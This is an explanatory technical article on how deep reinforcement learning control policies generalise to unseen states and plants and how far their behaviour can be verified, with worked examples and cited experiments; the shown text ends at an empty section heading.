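# Generalisation and verifiability of deep reinforcement learning policies in control

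## Policies, neural networks and feedback loops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise its total reward. In control engineering, the actions are settings of a physical system, such as a motor's torque, a valve's opening or a car's acceleration. Engineers call this system the plant. The policy is the rule that turns the plant's observed state into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024), in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, list stratospheric balloons, power grids and the magnets of fusion reactors among its applications.

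Two properties matter when deciding whether to trust such a policy with a real machine. Generalisation is good performance in states or conditions absent from training. Verifiability is the extent to which someone can prove that the policy, or the policy and plant together, will always or never do a stated thing. Both are hard to establish because nobody wrote down the rule the policy follows, and an engineer cannot tell from the network's parameters how it will behave.

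### A pendulum and the basic terms

Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a practice task in a widely used software library, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A rod swings from a fixed pivot, and the policy has to apply torque to swing it upright and keep it there. The *state* is whatever one needs to predict what happens next, here the rod's angle and its angular velocity. The network receives three numbers: the cosine and sine of the angle, and the velocity. The *action* is a torque anywhere between −2 and 2 newton-metres. After each action the simulator returns a *reward*

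r = −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 τ²)

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω the angular velocity and τ the torque. The best possible reward is 0, for a rod that stands upright and still with no torque, and the worst is about −16.3. An *episode* starts from a random angle and a small random velocity and ends after 200 steps.

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. A *value function* V(s) is the average return of a policy starting from state s, and Q(s, a) is the average return if action a is taken first and the policy is followed afterwards. Values depend on the policy as well as the state. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, shows this with a grid of squares beside a cliff. Squares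 along the edge have low value under a policy that moves at random, because it often falls off, and high value under the best policy, which goes straight past them to the goal.

For a small problem, a table could hold all these values. Dividing the pendulum's angle and velocity into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 cells. A six-jointed robot arm has twelve such quantities, so the same division gives 10²⁴ cells, more than any computer could fill. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network. Adjusting the formula for one state also changes its output for similar states, so training affects the network's output, for better or worse, even in states that were not in the training data.

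### Three ways to train a policy

Value learning estimates Q and derives the policy from it. When action a in state s earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm computes a new estimate of Q(s, a), equal to r plus γ times the highest Q available in s′, and moves the old estimate slightly towards it. The policy takes the action with the highest Q, with some random actions mixed in so that the data include alternatives. The neural version needs two stabilisers, which Jensen describes: a buffer of past steps that training samples at random, and a second copy of the network that is frozen for a while and used to compute the new estimates. Finding the highest Q is easy when there are only a few possible actions, but difficult when the action is continuous, such as a torque. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, point out that even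 three settings per joint give a seven-jointed arm 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without needing equations for the plant. For continuous actions, the network usually outputs a bell curve, from which each action is drawn at random during training. After a batch of runs, the algorithm calculates the advantage, A, which is the return that followed each action minus the return it expected from that state. It then shifts the weights along the average of A · ∇log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of the action. This makes actions with higher returns than expected more likely and those with lower returns less likely. The estimate is noisy, and one large update can ruin a working policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to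 change an action's probability by more than about 20% per update. Over seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The second average was negative because the version without the limit did far worse than random on one task.

An actor-critic method trains two networks together. The critic learns Q as in value learning, and the actor is the policy. In the algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues, the actor outputs one definite action. The algorithm computes which small change to that action would raise the critic's estimate, then adjusts the actor's weights to move its output in that direction. This removes the search over actions, but the actor now follows a critic that is still learning. On a car-racing game, some training runs produced policies that could complete a circuit, while others with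 the same algorithm and settings produced no sensible policy. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that training is not guaranteed to converge for two standard successors, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3.

After training, engineers usually discard the critic, freeze the actor's weights and stop sampling actions at random. For example, the flight controller in *Designing a Robust Low-Level Agnostic Controller for a Quadrotor* (2022) samples its actions in training and has a deterministic version for testing. The deployed policy is then a fixed function from state to action, so it is at least a well-defined object to analyse.

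### Inside the network

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple function σ to every component, giving σ(Wx + b) (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*). Without σ between them, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The last layer omits σ or uses one that keeps the action within limits. The two most common choices of σ are ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

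Schulman and colleagues used two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 64 tanh units each. A pendulum policy of that shape has 4,481 parameters, with 256 in the first layer, 4,160 in the second and 65 in the output. Other control policies are smaller or larger. The car-following policy in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has three inputs and one hidden layer of 30 units, or 151 parameters, and deeper versions did not do significantly better. The quadrotor work and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) both use two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. Weihing and Eivazi's *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three layers of 256 units for a robot arm, or more than 130,000 parameters.

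Researchers who want to prove things about a policy tend to use small networks. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) uses 32 and 16 ReLU units to balance a pole on a cart. ReLU suits proof because it makes the network piecewise linear. It may suit training less well, since a large comparison, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), found tanh the best activation and ReLU the worst. Small networks can still perform well, as the same study found that 16 to 32 units per layer gave the best policies on one simulated running task.

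Many policies use tanh as their output activation, whatever the inner layers use. The car-following network scales its final tanh so that the acceleration always lies between −3 and 3 m/s². This bound holds for every input and every setting of the weights, and it is about the only property of a trained network that is known without further analysis. Clipping the actions would enforce the same limit, but *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of an underwater vehicle, gives a reason to prefer tanh: the training gradient is zero beyond the clipping limit, so the network learns nothing from those samples.

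### Closing the loop

An image classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. A control policy's action helps to determine the next state, and so the next input. Policy and plant together form a closed loop, in which a small error at one step can grow over the following ones. The simplest plant that shows this has one number for its state:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

Here x is the deviation from a target (such as a tilt or a temperature error), u is the action and k counts control steps. With u = 0 the plant is unstable. A deviation of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and passes 6 at the tenth step. The linear feedback rule u = −0.7x changes the loop to x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), so the same deviation halves at every step and falls below 0.001 by the tenth.

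That line of algebra covers every starting state and also shows how much the plant can change before the loop stops being stable. If the coefficient is a instead of 1.2, the loop multiplies x by a − 0.7, and the deviation still dies away for any a between −0.3 and 1.7. With several state variables the coefficients become matrices, x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k), and Vernade and colleagues show that stability can be certified by checking a matrix inequality. The PID, the most common controller in industry, adds three terms, proportional to the error, to its accumulated sum and to its rate of change. The same kind of analysis applies to it when the plant is linear and the designer knows its equations. Real plants only approximate their equations, and Vernade and colleagues note that control theory also has designs that are optimal in theory but fragile in practice.

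Replacing the linear rule with a network π changes the loop to x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + π(x(k)), which has no single number to check. The loop may shrink deviations in one region and amplify them in another, so checking it requires some examination of every region. A network that is harder to check can still perform well. In the underwater-vehicle study, PPO was among the strongest controllers, as was feedback linearisation, a conventional method that cancels the plant's known nonlinear terms.

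Digital controllers also act only at intervals. The computer reads the state, computes an action and holds it until the next control step, which is called a zero-order hold. Weihing and Eivazi simulate their arm's physics in steps of 2 milliseconds and let the policy act every 20 steps, so each command lasts 40 milliseconds. At the slow extreme, *Reinforcement Learning in Control Theory* (2023) simulates a system in steps of a hundredth of a day and holds each action for 700 steps, or one week. The interval is part of the design because it can change whether a control rule works. If the controller of the running example takes a reading only at every fourth step and holds u = −0.7x in between, a deviation of 1 goes to 0.5, −0.1, −0.82 and −1.68, so the rule that halved the deviation at every step now makes it grow. A check that covers only the moments of decision can also miss an unsafe state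 between them.

Adaptive control is the classical method for controlling a plant whose equations are uncertain or drift over time. The controller keeps a simple form, such as u = −Kx, and a second rule adjusts the gain K during operation. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to 1950s autopilots for fast aircraft, where one fixed set of gains worked in only a small part of the flight envelope. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how the plant should respond, and the adjustment rule changes K to reduce the difference between that response and the actual one. An early version, the MIT rule, followed the gradient of the error and could make the loop unstable. Researchers then derived the adjustment rule from a stability argument instead. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) dates full stability proofs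 for the discrete-time schemes to the end of the 1970s, and those proofs held only under ideal conditions. Disturbances and unmodelled dynamics could still make the schemes fail, and research in the 1980s largely aimed to make them robust. A deep reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights does not adjust itself in this way during operation, although a designer can give it memory or let it keep learning.

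### Three claims about a policy that works

Saying that a policy works can mean that it scores well on average, that it keeps working in new conditions, or that it never does some stated unsafe thing. For u = −0.7x, algebra is enough to check all three. A neural network can meet one of these standards and fail another, as a small change to the running example shows. Suppose a policy equals −0.7x everywhere except between 0.90 and 0.91, where it outputs 0. (A ReLU network can approximate this as closely as desired, with steep ramps at the edges.) Each run starts at random between −1 and 1, and any state outside that interval is unsafe. About one start in 200 falls in the faulty range. If a run's score is the sum of its squared states, with lower scores better, the flaw raises the average score by about 1.5%, which few people would notice. But a run that starts at 0.905 moves to 1.086, so the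 policy is unsafe, and a hundred random tests would miss this about six times in ten.

Training optimises average performance, and most papers report it. Repeated runs under the training conditions give direct evidence of it. Weihing and Eivazi tested each of their policies in 4,096 simulated environments. The best policy for one make of arm reached its target in 96.1% of episodes, but the arm hit itself in 2.2%. Whether a self-collision about every 45 episodes is tolerable depends on the workplace. Policies can also be hard to tell apart by their reward. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* trained sixteen pole-balancing networks from different random seeds, and all of them ended with high reward.

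A claim about how a policy behaves in new conditions needs evidence from new conditions, or a theory that connects them to the old ones. Vernade and colleagues trained a SAC policy to make a simulated two-legged robot run. When they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might do, performance dropped drastically. Adding a model-reference adaptive controller underneath the policy restored the joints' behaviour, but it required changes that sacrificed the theoretical guarantees. Controlled experiments like this isolate one change at a time. Simulation tests can vary many conditions at once, but their conclusions depend on how well the sampled conditions cover the real ones, as *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) stresses. Operating records have the advantage that nobody chose the conditions, but they cover only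 conditions that happened to occur.

A claim that a policy never does something covers every state in a set, not just a sample. One bad run refutes it, but no number of clean runs can prove it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give this as the reason for formal verification, which proves that a specification holds for all states in a stated set. They also distinguish proofs about one decision from proofs about a whole trajectory, since a policy that is robust at every step can still reach an unsafe state as small errors build up. Adding penalties to the reward does not prove that a policy is safe either. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) classes such penalties as encouraging safe behaviour, and ranks them below methods that certify it.

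Regulators and other assessors have to decide which of these claims an operator is making and whether the evidence supports it. Even a proof does not settle whether a policy will work under new conditions, because it holds only for the model its author wrote down. For example, it is easy to prove that u = −0.7x keeps x between −1 and 1 when the coefficient is 1.2. If wear or a heavier load raises the coefficient to 1.8, that proof no longer applies to the plant, and the loop multiplies the deviation by 1.1 at every step.

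## The theory of how networks carry a policy to unseen states

A table stores a separate number for each state, so it contains nothing about states that training never reached, and learning the right action in one cell does not help in the next. A six-jointed robot arm has twelve state variables. With only ten bins for each variable, the table has 10¹² cells, and a controller that acts 100 times a second would need about 317 years to visit each cell once.

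A network avoids this because it uses the same weights to compute its output at every state. A short derivation gives the quantity that determines whether this sharing helps or harms at a particular unseen state.

### How an update at one state reaches another

Let f(x; θ) be the network's output at state x, where θ stands for all its weights. The output can be a value or an action. Suppose the output at x falls short of its training target by δ. A gradient step of size α changes the weights to

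θ′ = θ + α δ ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at x. The output at another state x′ responds to the same change in the weights. To first order, it moves by

f(x′; θ′) − f(x′; θ) ≈ α δ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The inner product on the right is large and positive when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In a table, every cell has its own weight, so the inner product for two different cells is zero.

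With a straight-line value estimate, V(x) = wx + b, an update at one state can also make the estimate worse at another. The gradient with respect to (w, b) is (x, 1), so the inner product of the gradients at x and x′ is xx′ + 1. With α = 0.1, an update for an error of 1 at x = 1 raises V(1) by 0.2 and V(0.9) by 0.19, does not change V(−1), and lowers V(−2) by 0.1. If V(−2) was already right or too low, the update made it less accurate.

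*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) calls this effect interference whether it helps or harms. For squared errors, the loss at x′ falls when δ(x) δ(x′) ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) is positive and rises when it is negative. Generalisation and harmful interference therefore come from the same mechanism, and a designer cannot remove one without weakening the other.

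The inner product changes as the weights change, which makes it hard to predict a whole training run. It stays constant only in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where theorists call it the neural tangent kernel and can solve the training equations exactly. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) extended this theory to value learning with changing batches of data and temporarily frozen targets. They assumed a deterministic environment and tested the result on a grid world. A control policy with 64 units per layer is far from infinitely wide, and its learned features change during training, so the constant kernel is at best an approximation.

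Actor-critic methods train two sets of weights, and each disturbs the other. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) derives the kernel expressions for this case. An update to the critic changes its slope at states outside the batch, which changes the direction in which the actor will later move there. An update to the actor also changes the actions at those states. This can improve the actions even though the batch held no data about those states, but the improvement may be illusory because the critic's estimates are shifting at the same time.

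### Choosing from infinitely many actions

No program can compare the Q of every possible torque, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that running a numerical search at every control step is too slow with large networks. Their actor network outputs an action μ(s) directly. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, had proved the formula for training it:

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) · ∇a Q(s, a) ], with the second gradient taken at a = μ(s)

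Here J is the average return, and E is an average over the states the policy visits, with later ones discounted. The gradient of Q gives the direction to move the action, and the gradient of μ gives the change in the weights that moves it that way. Changing the policy also changes the distribution of states it visits, but Silver and colleagues proved that the formula needs no extra term for this shift.

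The one-number plant from the previous section shows how such an update affects other states. Suppose the rule is u = −Kx with K = 0.5, and the critic's estimate at x = 1 is −(a + 0.7)², which peaks at a = −0.7. The rule outputs −0.5, where the slope of the estimate is −0.4. Since μ changes by −1 for each unit of K at this state, the product is 0.4, and a step of size 0.1 raises K to 0.54. The action at x = 1 becomes −0.54, and the action at x = −2 moves from 1 to 1.08, although the training data included nothing at x = −2. For a linear plant this second change is also an improvement, because the same gain suits every state, but an update to a network's weights is not guaranteed to improve its actions at unseen states.

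PPO and similar methods instead draw each training action from a bell curve, or Gaussian. If its mean is μ(s) and its standard deviation is a fixed σ, then for a single action

∇θ log π(a|s) = (a − μ(s)) ∇θ μ(s) / σ²

If an action above the mean earns more than expected, the stochastic policy gradient raises the mean. It does not use the slope of Q, but it must average over actions as well as states, which can take many more samples when there are many actuators. Silver and colleagues proved that it converges to the deterministic gradient as the policy's standard deviation σ shrinks to zero.

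The deterministic formula uses the true Q, but an algorithm has only the critic's estimate. A critic can be nearly right about values and still have the wrong slope, and then the actor moves the wrong way. Silver and colleagues show that an approximate critic leaves the gradient unbiased if it is linear in certain features computed from the actor and minimises the error in the slope. Lillicrap and colleagues use an ordinary deep network as the critic, which does not satisfy those conditions.

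### Why value learning tends to memorise

Most critics learn with the value-learning update from the previous section, called temporal-difference (TD) learning. It uses one estimate as the target for another, which is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo learning instead waits until the episode ends and uses the return that followed as the target.

Bengio and colleagues found that temporal-difference (TD) learning tends to under-generalise. In three Atari games, they updated a network at one recorded moment and measured how its error changed at moments up to 30 steps before and after. When the network was learning to reproduce the values of an already trained agent, the errors at neighbouring moments also fell, mostly within ten steps. With Q-learning, this effect was more than ten times smaller and faded over fewer steps. They describe the resulting networks as memorising their data, somewhat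 like a lookup table.

Their explanation concerns the signs of the errors. Consider six successive states with no rewards or discounting, and value estimates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each estimate before the last is one below its target, which is the next state's estimate, so an update that raises one of them and its neighbours moves them all in the right direction. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are equally large but alternate in sign, and an update at one state pushes half of the others the wrong way. In support, Bengio and colleagues found that gradients at neighbouring states became more alike as they reduced the amount of bootstrapping.

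Their evidence on performance in unseen conditions is weaker. They trained agents to classify images that were mostly hidden at first, then tested them on new images. With enough training data, less interference was associated with a larger drop in performance on new images. When they pooled the value-learning runs across all amounts of data, the correlation was too low to show a clear trend.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical reason for the memorising. They split the error in a value function into patterns over the states. Each pattern has a number c, such that averaging the pattern over the next states multiplies it by c. A smooth pattern, which barely changes from one state to the next, has c near 1. A pattern that flips sign at every step has c = −1. In a table trained by TD learning for a time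 t, the error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to

exp(−t(1 − γc))

With γ = 0.99, TD learning shrinks the error in the smoothest pattern at a rate of 0.01 and in the most jagged at 1.99, about 200 times faster. Monte Carlo learning shrinks the error in every pattern at the same rate of 1. Networks are best at carrying smooth patterns to new states, but TD learning fits those patterns last. Lyle and colleagues add that fitting jagged targets early in training pushes the network towards weights with little interference, a structure it tends to keep.

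They tested this with a measure they call update rank. They update a network on many states, one at a time, and record how each update changes the value of every state. The resulting matrix is diagonal and has full rank for a table, and has rank one for a model with one parameter. Deep Q-networks trained on games with frequent rewards developed matrices like a table's, while networks trained without any reward, and so without jagged targets, kept a low rank.

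Update rank also differs between value learning and policy gradients. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ten levels per game in ProcGen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. When the actor and critic shared no weights, the critic's update rank was markedly higher than the other networks', at least early in training. Policy gradients are noisy, but they do not pull the actor's output towards a bootstrapped target, and Lyle and colleagues see no reason why noise alone should discourage generalisation in the same way.

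A policy can also be simpler than its value function. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that the same features often express a policy more easily than a value function. In the running example, the policy u = −0.7x is linear, but if the reward is −x², its value function is quadratic, −x²/(1 − 0.25γ).

All these measurements come from games with image inputs and a short list of actions. A control policy usually reads a few physical quantities that vary smoothly, so the effect may be weaker there. However, the actor of Lillicrap and colleagues learns from the gradient of a TD-trained critic, and a critic that generalises poorly would give it poor gradients in rarely visited states.

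### Confirmation and revision since 2025

Lyle and colleagues proposed distillation as a remedy. Once the policy is trained, a fresh network learns to copy it, without being trained on the non-smooth early targets. In their ProcGen tests, the generalisation gap was no worse for the copy than for the original, and in several games the copy scored significantly better on new levels. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the smoothness argument explains this only indirectly, since it concerns TD learning rather than distillation.

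A generalisation bound has been proved for policy distillation in tasks with a symmetry. In one example, a robot arm reaches for a central goal. It is trained with its shoulder at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees around that goal and can be tested at any angle. The bound depends on κ, the largest mismatch between a possible rotation and the nearest one in training. For rotations in a plane, four training angles give κ = 0.77 and eight give 0.39. Training on more varied states and averaging several distilled copies both improve the bound, and both also helped in experiments that did not strictly meet its assumptions. The theory assumes infinitely wide networks and a symmetry that leaves the best action unchanged. Many plants lack such a symmetry, for example because gravity pulls in one direction.

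In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) give evidence against the memorising account. They prove that TD updates can teach a two-layer ReLU critic useful features from the start. With d inputs, a full update responds to the true pattern 2(d + 1) times as strongly as one that trains only the output layer, or 26 times as strongly for a twelve-variable state. They also show that a critic for a late stage of the task can usefully train the critic for an earlier stage before the late-stage critic is accurate.

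Their proof covers a family of tasks constructed for it. The pattern to learn is quadratic, hence smooth, and the next state depends only weakly on the present one, since its probability density never differs from uniform by more than half. In a physical plant that takes a step every few milliseconds, the next state is almost the same as the present one, and the problem Bengio and colleagues describe arises between such neighbouring states. The two results are compatible because TD learning can produce features that generalise, but whether it does depends on the task.

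*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) tests stitching, which means solving a new task by joining parts of different training episodes. In its grid world, agents learned to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of a board and then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a TD method was nearly perfect on the new task while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse, the reverse of what the memorising account might suggest. With four boxes, the TD method's success rate also fell to zero, as it strayed into arrangements absent from training.

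In a second task, where every test state had appeared in training, most Monte Carlo and TD methods did almost as well on new combinations as on old ones. Enlarging the critic narrowed the remaining gap more than switching between the two methods did. These results weaken any general claim that bootstrapping is the main obstacle to generalisation. However, the experiments had no separate actor and only six discrete actions, so they do not show how a larger critic would affect a torque controller.

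### When value estimates diverge

Generalisation can also corrupt a critic's learning targets. Suppose action a earns a reward r in state s and leads to a similar state s′. Raising Q(s, a) also raises Q(s′, a), which raises the next target for Q(s, a). *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) analyses this loop and finds that the inflated estimate converges to a finite limit when training repeatedly replays a single transition. If the two estimates rise exactly together, that limit is r/(1 − γ), or 100r for γ = 0.99, even if the true return is only r.

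The growth has no limit when the next state's estimate rises sufficiently faster than the present one's. A well-known example needs one weight w and two states, with V(s₁) = w and V(s₂) = 2w. State s₁ leads to s₂, the episode then ends, and all rewards are zero, so the right answer is w = 0. An update at s₁ moves w towards γ · 2w:

w ← w + α(2γw − w)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates, an initial error of 1 grows to more than 11,000.

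The example diverges because training never updates s₂. A policy that generates its own data visits s₂ each time it leaves s₁, and an update there subtracts 4αw, which more than cancels the growth. Off-policy learning uses data that another policy produced, and such data can contain s₁ far more often than s₂. Lyle and colleagues cite proofs from the 1990s that off-policy TD learning with function approximation has no general guarantee of convergence. Replay buffers make training off-policy because they hold actions from older versions of the policy.

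Freezing the target for a while does not stop w from diverging in this example. If w settles completely at each frozen target before the algorithm copies it, w grows by a factor of 1.98 with each copy. In practice, though, frozen or slowly moving targets help a great deal, and Lillicrap and colleagues needed slow copies of both actor and critic to train without divergence. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2020 convergence proof for deep Q-learning with sufficiently wide networks, and a 2024 proof for periodically updated targets in overparameterised linear networks on a fixed dataset. The 2020 proof also relies on conditions on the data, which Li and colleagues list and which an engineer can seldom check for a real plant.

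Weak interference protects the targets and stabilises training, as Lyle and colleagues point out, but it also stops the critic from generalising. Divergence tends to show up during training, but its absence is only weak evidence of how a successfully trained policy will act in a state it has not met.

### Where the training data end

Universal approximation theorems, often cited as a reason to trust networks with control, guarantee that for any continuous policy on a closed, bounded set of states, and for any tolerance, some large enough network stays within that tolerance of the policy over the whole set. They do not guarantee that training will find that network's weights, and they do not cover states outside the set. They also apply to bad policies, including a continuous version of the one in the previous section that failed between 0.90 and 0.91.

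Classical learning theory bounds the error on new data by counting how many functions the learner could have chosen. Lyle (2022) explains in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that a deep network can express so many functions that these bounds become vacuous, meaning that they allow any error. The standard bounds also assume that new data come from the same process as the training data. In a closed loop, however, a policy's actions affect its later inputs, so a small error can take it to states that were rare in training.

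Each unit in a ReLU network computes zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the network divides the state space into finitely many regions and is affine (linear plus a constant) in each. Any straight ray outwards from the data crosses finitely many region boundaries, so beyond some point the network is affine along it. Training does not ensure that the network's slope there is sensible.

Suppose that training covers states between −1 and 1 and produces

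π(x) = −0.7x + 0.9 max(0, x − 1)

Inside the training range the second term is zero and the policy is exactly the good rule. The term's gradient is also zero there, so training never corrects the weight 0.9, which may be left over from initialisation. Beyond x = 1 the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) becomes x(k+1) = 1.4x(k) − 0.9. A state that starts at 2 still returns to the training range, but any state that starts above 2.25 diverges. Tests between −1 and 1 cannot reveal this. A tanh at the output keeps the action within limits, but far along most rays it holds the action at one of those limits.

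A Lipschitz constant limits how much a policy's action can change between tested states. It is a number L such that the network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. An engineer who knows L can use the action at a tested state to bound the action at any nearby state. If the network uses ReLU or tanh activations, whose slopes never exceed 1, multiplying the norms of its weight matrices (the most each can stretch an input) gives a valid L.

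That product is usually much larger than the true constant. For example, the rule −0.7x can be written as a network with two ReLU units, −0.7 max(0, x) + 0.7 max(0, −x). Its layers have norms of about 1.41 and 0.99, so the product is 1.4, twice the true constant, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never active together. These overestimates multiply as layers are added. Overestimating L by a factor of two halves the distance that one test covers, so twelve dimensions require roughly 2¹² = 4,096 times as many tests. The true constant may also be very large, as Bengio and colleagues note, so even an exact calculation can leave a policy's behaviour between tests almost unconstrained. Experiments are needed to determine how sensitive trained policies are in practice.

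Lipschitz constants also appear in bounds on the return. Weltevrede and colleagues restate a 2023 bound that limits how much return a policy loses, based on the average distance between its actions and the best policy's. The bound holds only if γL_T(1 + L_π) is below 1, where L_T is the Lipschitz constant of the plant and L_π that of the policy. For the running example with u = −0.7x, L_T is 1.2 and L_π is 0.7, so with γ = 0.99 the expression is about 2.02 and the bound does not apply, even though this loop halves every deviation at each step. Lipschitz constants measure the size of a response but not its sign, so the calculation adds the policy's effect to the plant's instability, although the feedback subtracts from it.

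### A finite set of training contexts

Even a policy that acts correctly in every state of its training plant may be used on a different plant. A context is the set of conditions that stay fixed during an episode, such as mass, friction or wind. According to *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), deep reinforcement learning policies tend to overfit to the contexts they trained in. The size of the resulting performance drop has to be measured, but part of the problem does not depend on the network or the algorithm.

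Consider a motor that may be wired in either direction:

x(k+1) = x(k) + b u(k), with b = 1 or b = −1

If training includes only b = 1, the best policy is u = −x, which reaches the target in one step. With b = −1, the same policy doubles the deviation at every step. Training in both contexts does not solve this if the policy's only input is x, because any action that moves the plant towards the target in one context moves it away in the other. A policy with memory can infer b from how x changes after the first action and act correctly from the second step on.

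This matches a more general 2023 result reported in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For some families of contexts, no method can find the best policy for each environment without first gathering experience in it, though a little experience is enough. The 2025 paper therefore aims for a small average shortfall across contexts.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) makes the stronger claim that the problem arises even when the policy observes the full state. Because the agent trains on a limited number of contexts, it is uncertain which environment it is in, as though part of the state were hidden. In one example, the agent guesses what an image shows and receives a penalty for each wrong guess until it is right. It can memorise the label of every training image, so the best policy on those images is always right on the first guess.

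Suppose an agent must keep guessing an image's label until it is right. On a new image, it might reasonably put 60% on one label, 30% on another and 10% on a third. A policy that always names the most likely label will be wrong 40% of the time, and will then repeat that answer forever. Trying the labels in order of likelihood takes 1.5 guesses on average and never more than three. So the best policy in training can be arbitrarily bad outside it, and the better one needs memory, or at least some randomness, to avoid getting stuck on a mistake. Ordinary image classification allows only one guess, so naming the most likely label is the right choice, which is why supervised learning can often ignore this kind of uncertainty.

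A robot that judges the weight of a load from a camera image could fail in the same way. If it trained on twenty loads and learned to recognise each one, training never required it to revise its estimate when a lift went badly. A feedforward policy has no memory, so it cannot make this revision unless the designer includes past measurements in its input. Engineers also usually switch off the policy's random sampling before deployment, so it cannot escape a repeated mistake by chance either.

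## Experiments on policies in new conditions

Theory explains why a policy can fail on a plant that differs from its training plant, but not how much performance a particular policy will lose. To measure that loss, researchers train a policy on one set of contexts, freeze its weights, and run it in contexts it was not trained on. They call this zero-shot testing because the policy gets no further training before the test.

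### The standard design

The usual experiment has three sets of contexts: the training set, a set of new contexts from inside the training range, and a set from outside it. The generalisation gap is the average return in the training contexts minus the average return in the new ones.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee et al., 2026) uses this design on 14 simulated tasks. In its pole-balancing task, the training poles are between 0.3 and 0.85 long in the simulator's units. The inside-range test uses other lengths from the same interval, and the outside-range test uses lengths from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.85 to 2.0. Each set contains 20 contexts. Every policy runs ten episodes in each context, and the whole experiment is repeated with ten random seeds.

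In five of the tasks, only physical quantities such as gravity, friction or motor strength vary. In the other nine, the effects of actions can also be reversed or swapped, as if a motor were wired backwards or two control cables were exchanged. The table compares two policies. One is fixed and was trained on all 20 contexts without being told which it is in. The other has memory and estimates the context from recent motion. Scores of 0 and 1 correspond to fixed lower and upper bounds on each task's return.

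| What varies | Policy | Training contexts | New, inside range | New, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantities only | Fixed | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Physical quantities only | With memory | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Action effects too | Fixed | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Action effects too | With memory | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Neither policy lost performance on new contexts inside the range, so 20 training contexts were enough to cover two varying quantities. Both performed worse outside the range. The table also shows that the gap is a poor measure on its own. When action effects vary, the gap is 0.07 for the fixed policy and 0.11 for the policy with memory, yet the policy with memory scores about twice as high outside the range. The fixed policy has a small gap because it already performed poorly in training.

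A policy may score lower outside its training range because it generalises poorly or because the new contexts are harder. In a task where the policy must swing a ball into a cup, gravity ranges from 8 to 12 in training but from 1 to 20 in the outside test. Even the best possible controller might score lower at those extremes. Separating the two causes requires a reference, such as a policy trained in the test contexts.

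An average over contexts can hide a rare failure, just as an average over starting states can. Benad and colleagues summarise their runs with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This makes comparisons between algorithms less sensitive to odd runs, but those runs may be the ones that matter for a safety assessment. A random sample of 20 contexts also has about an 82% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of all contexts.

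### New states on a familiar plant

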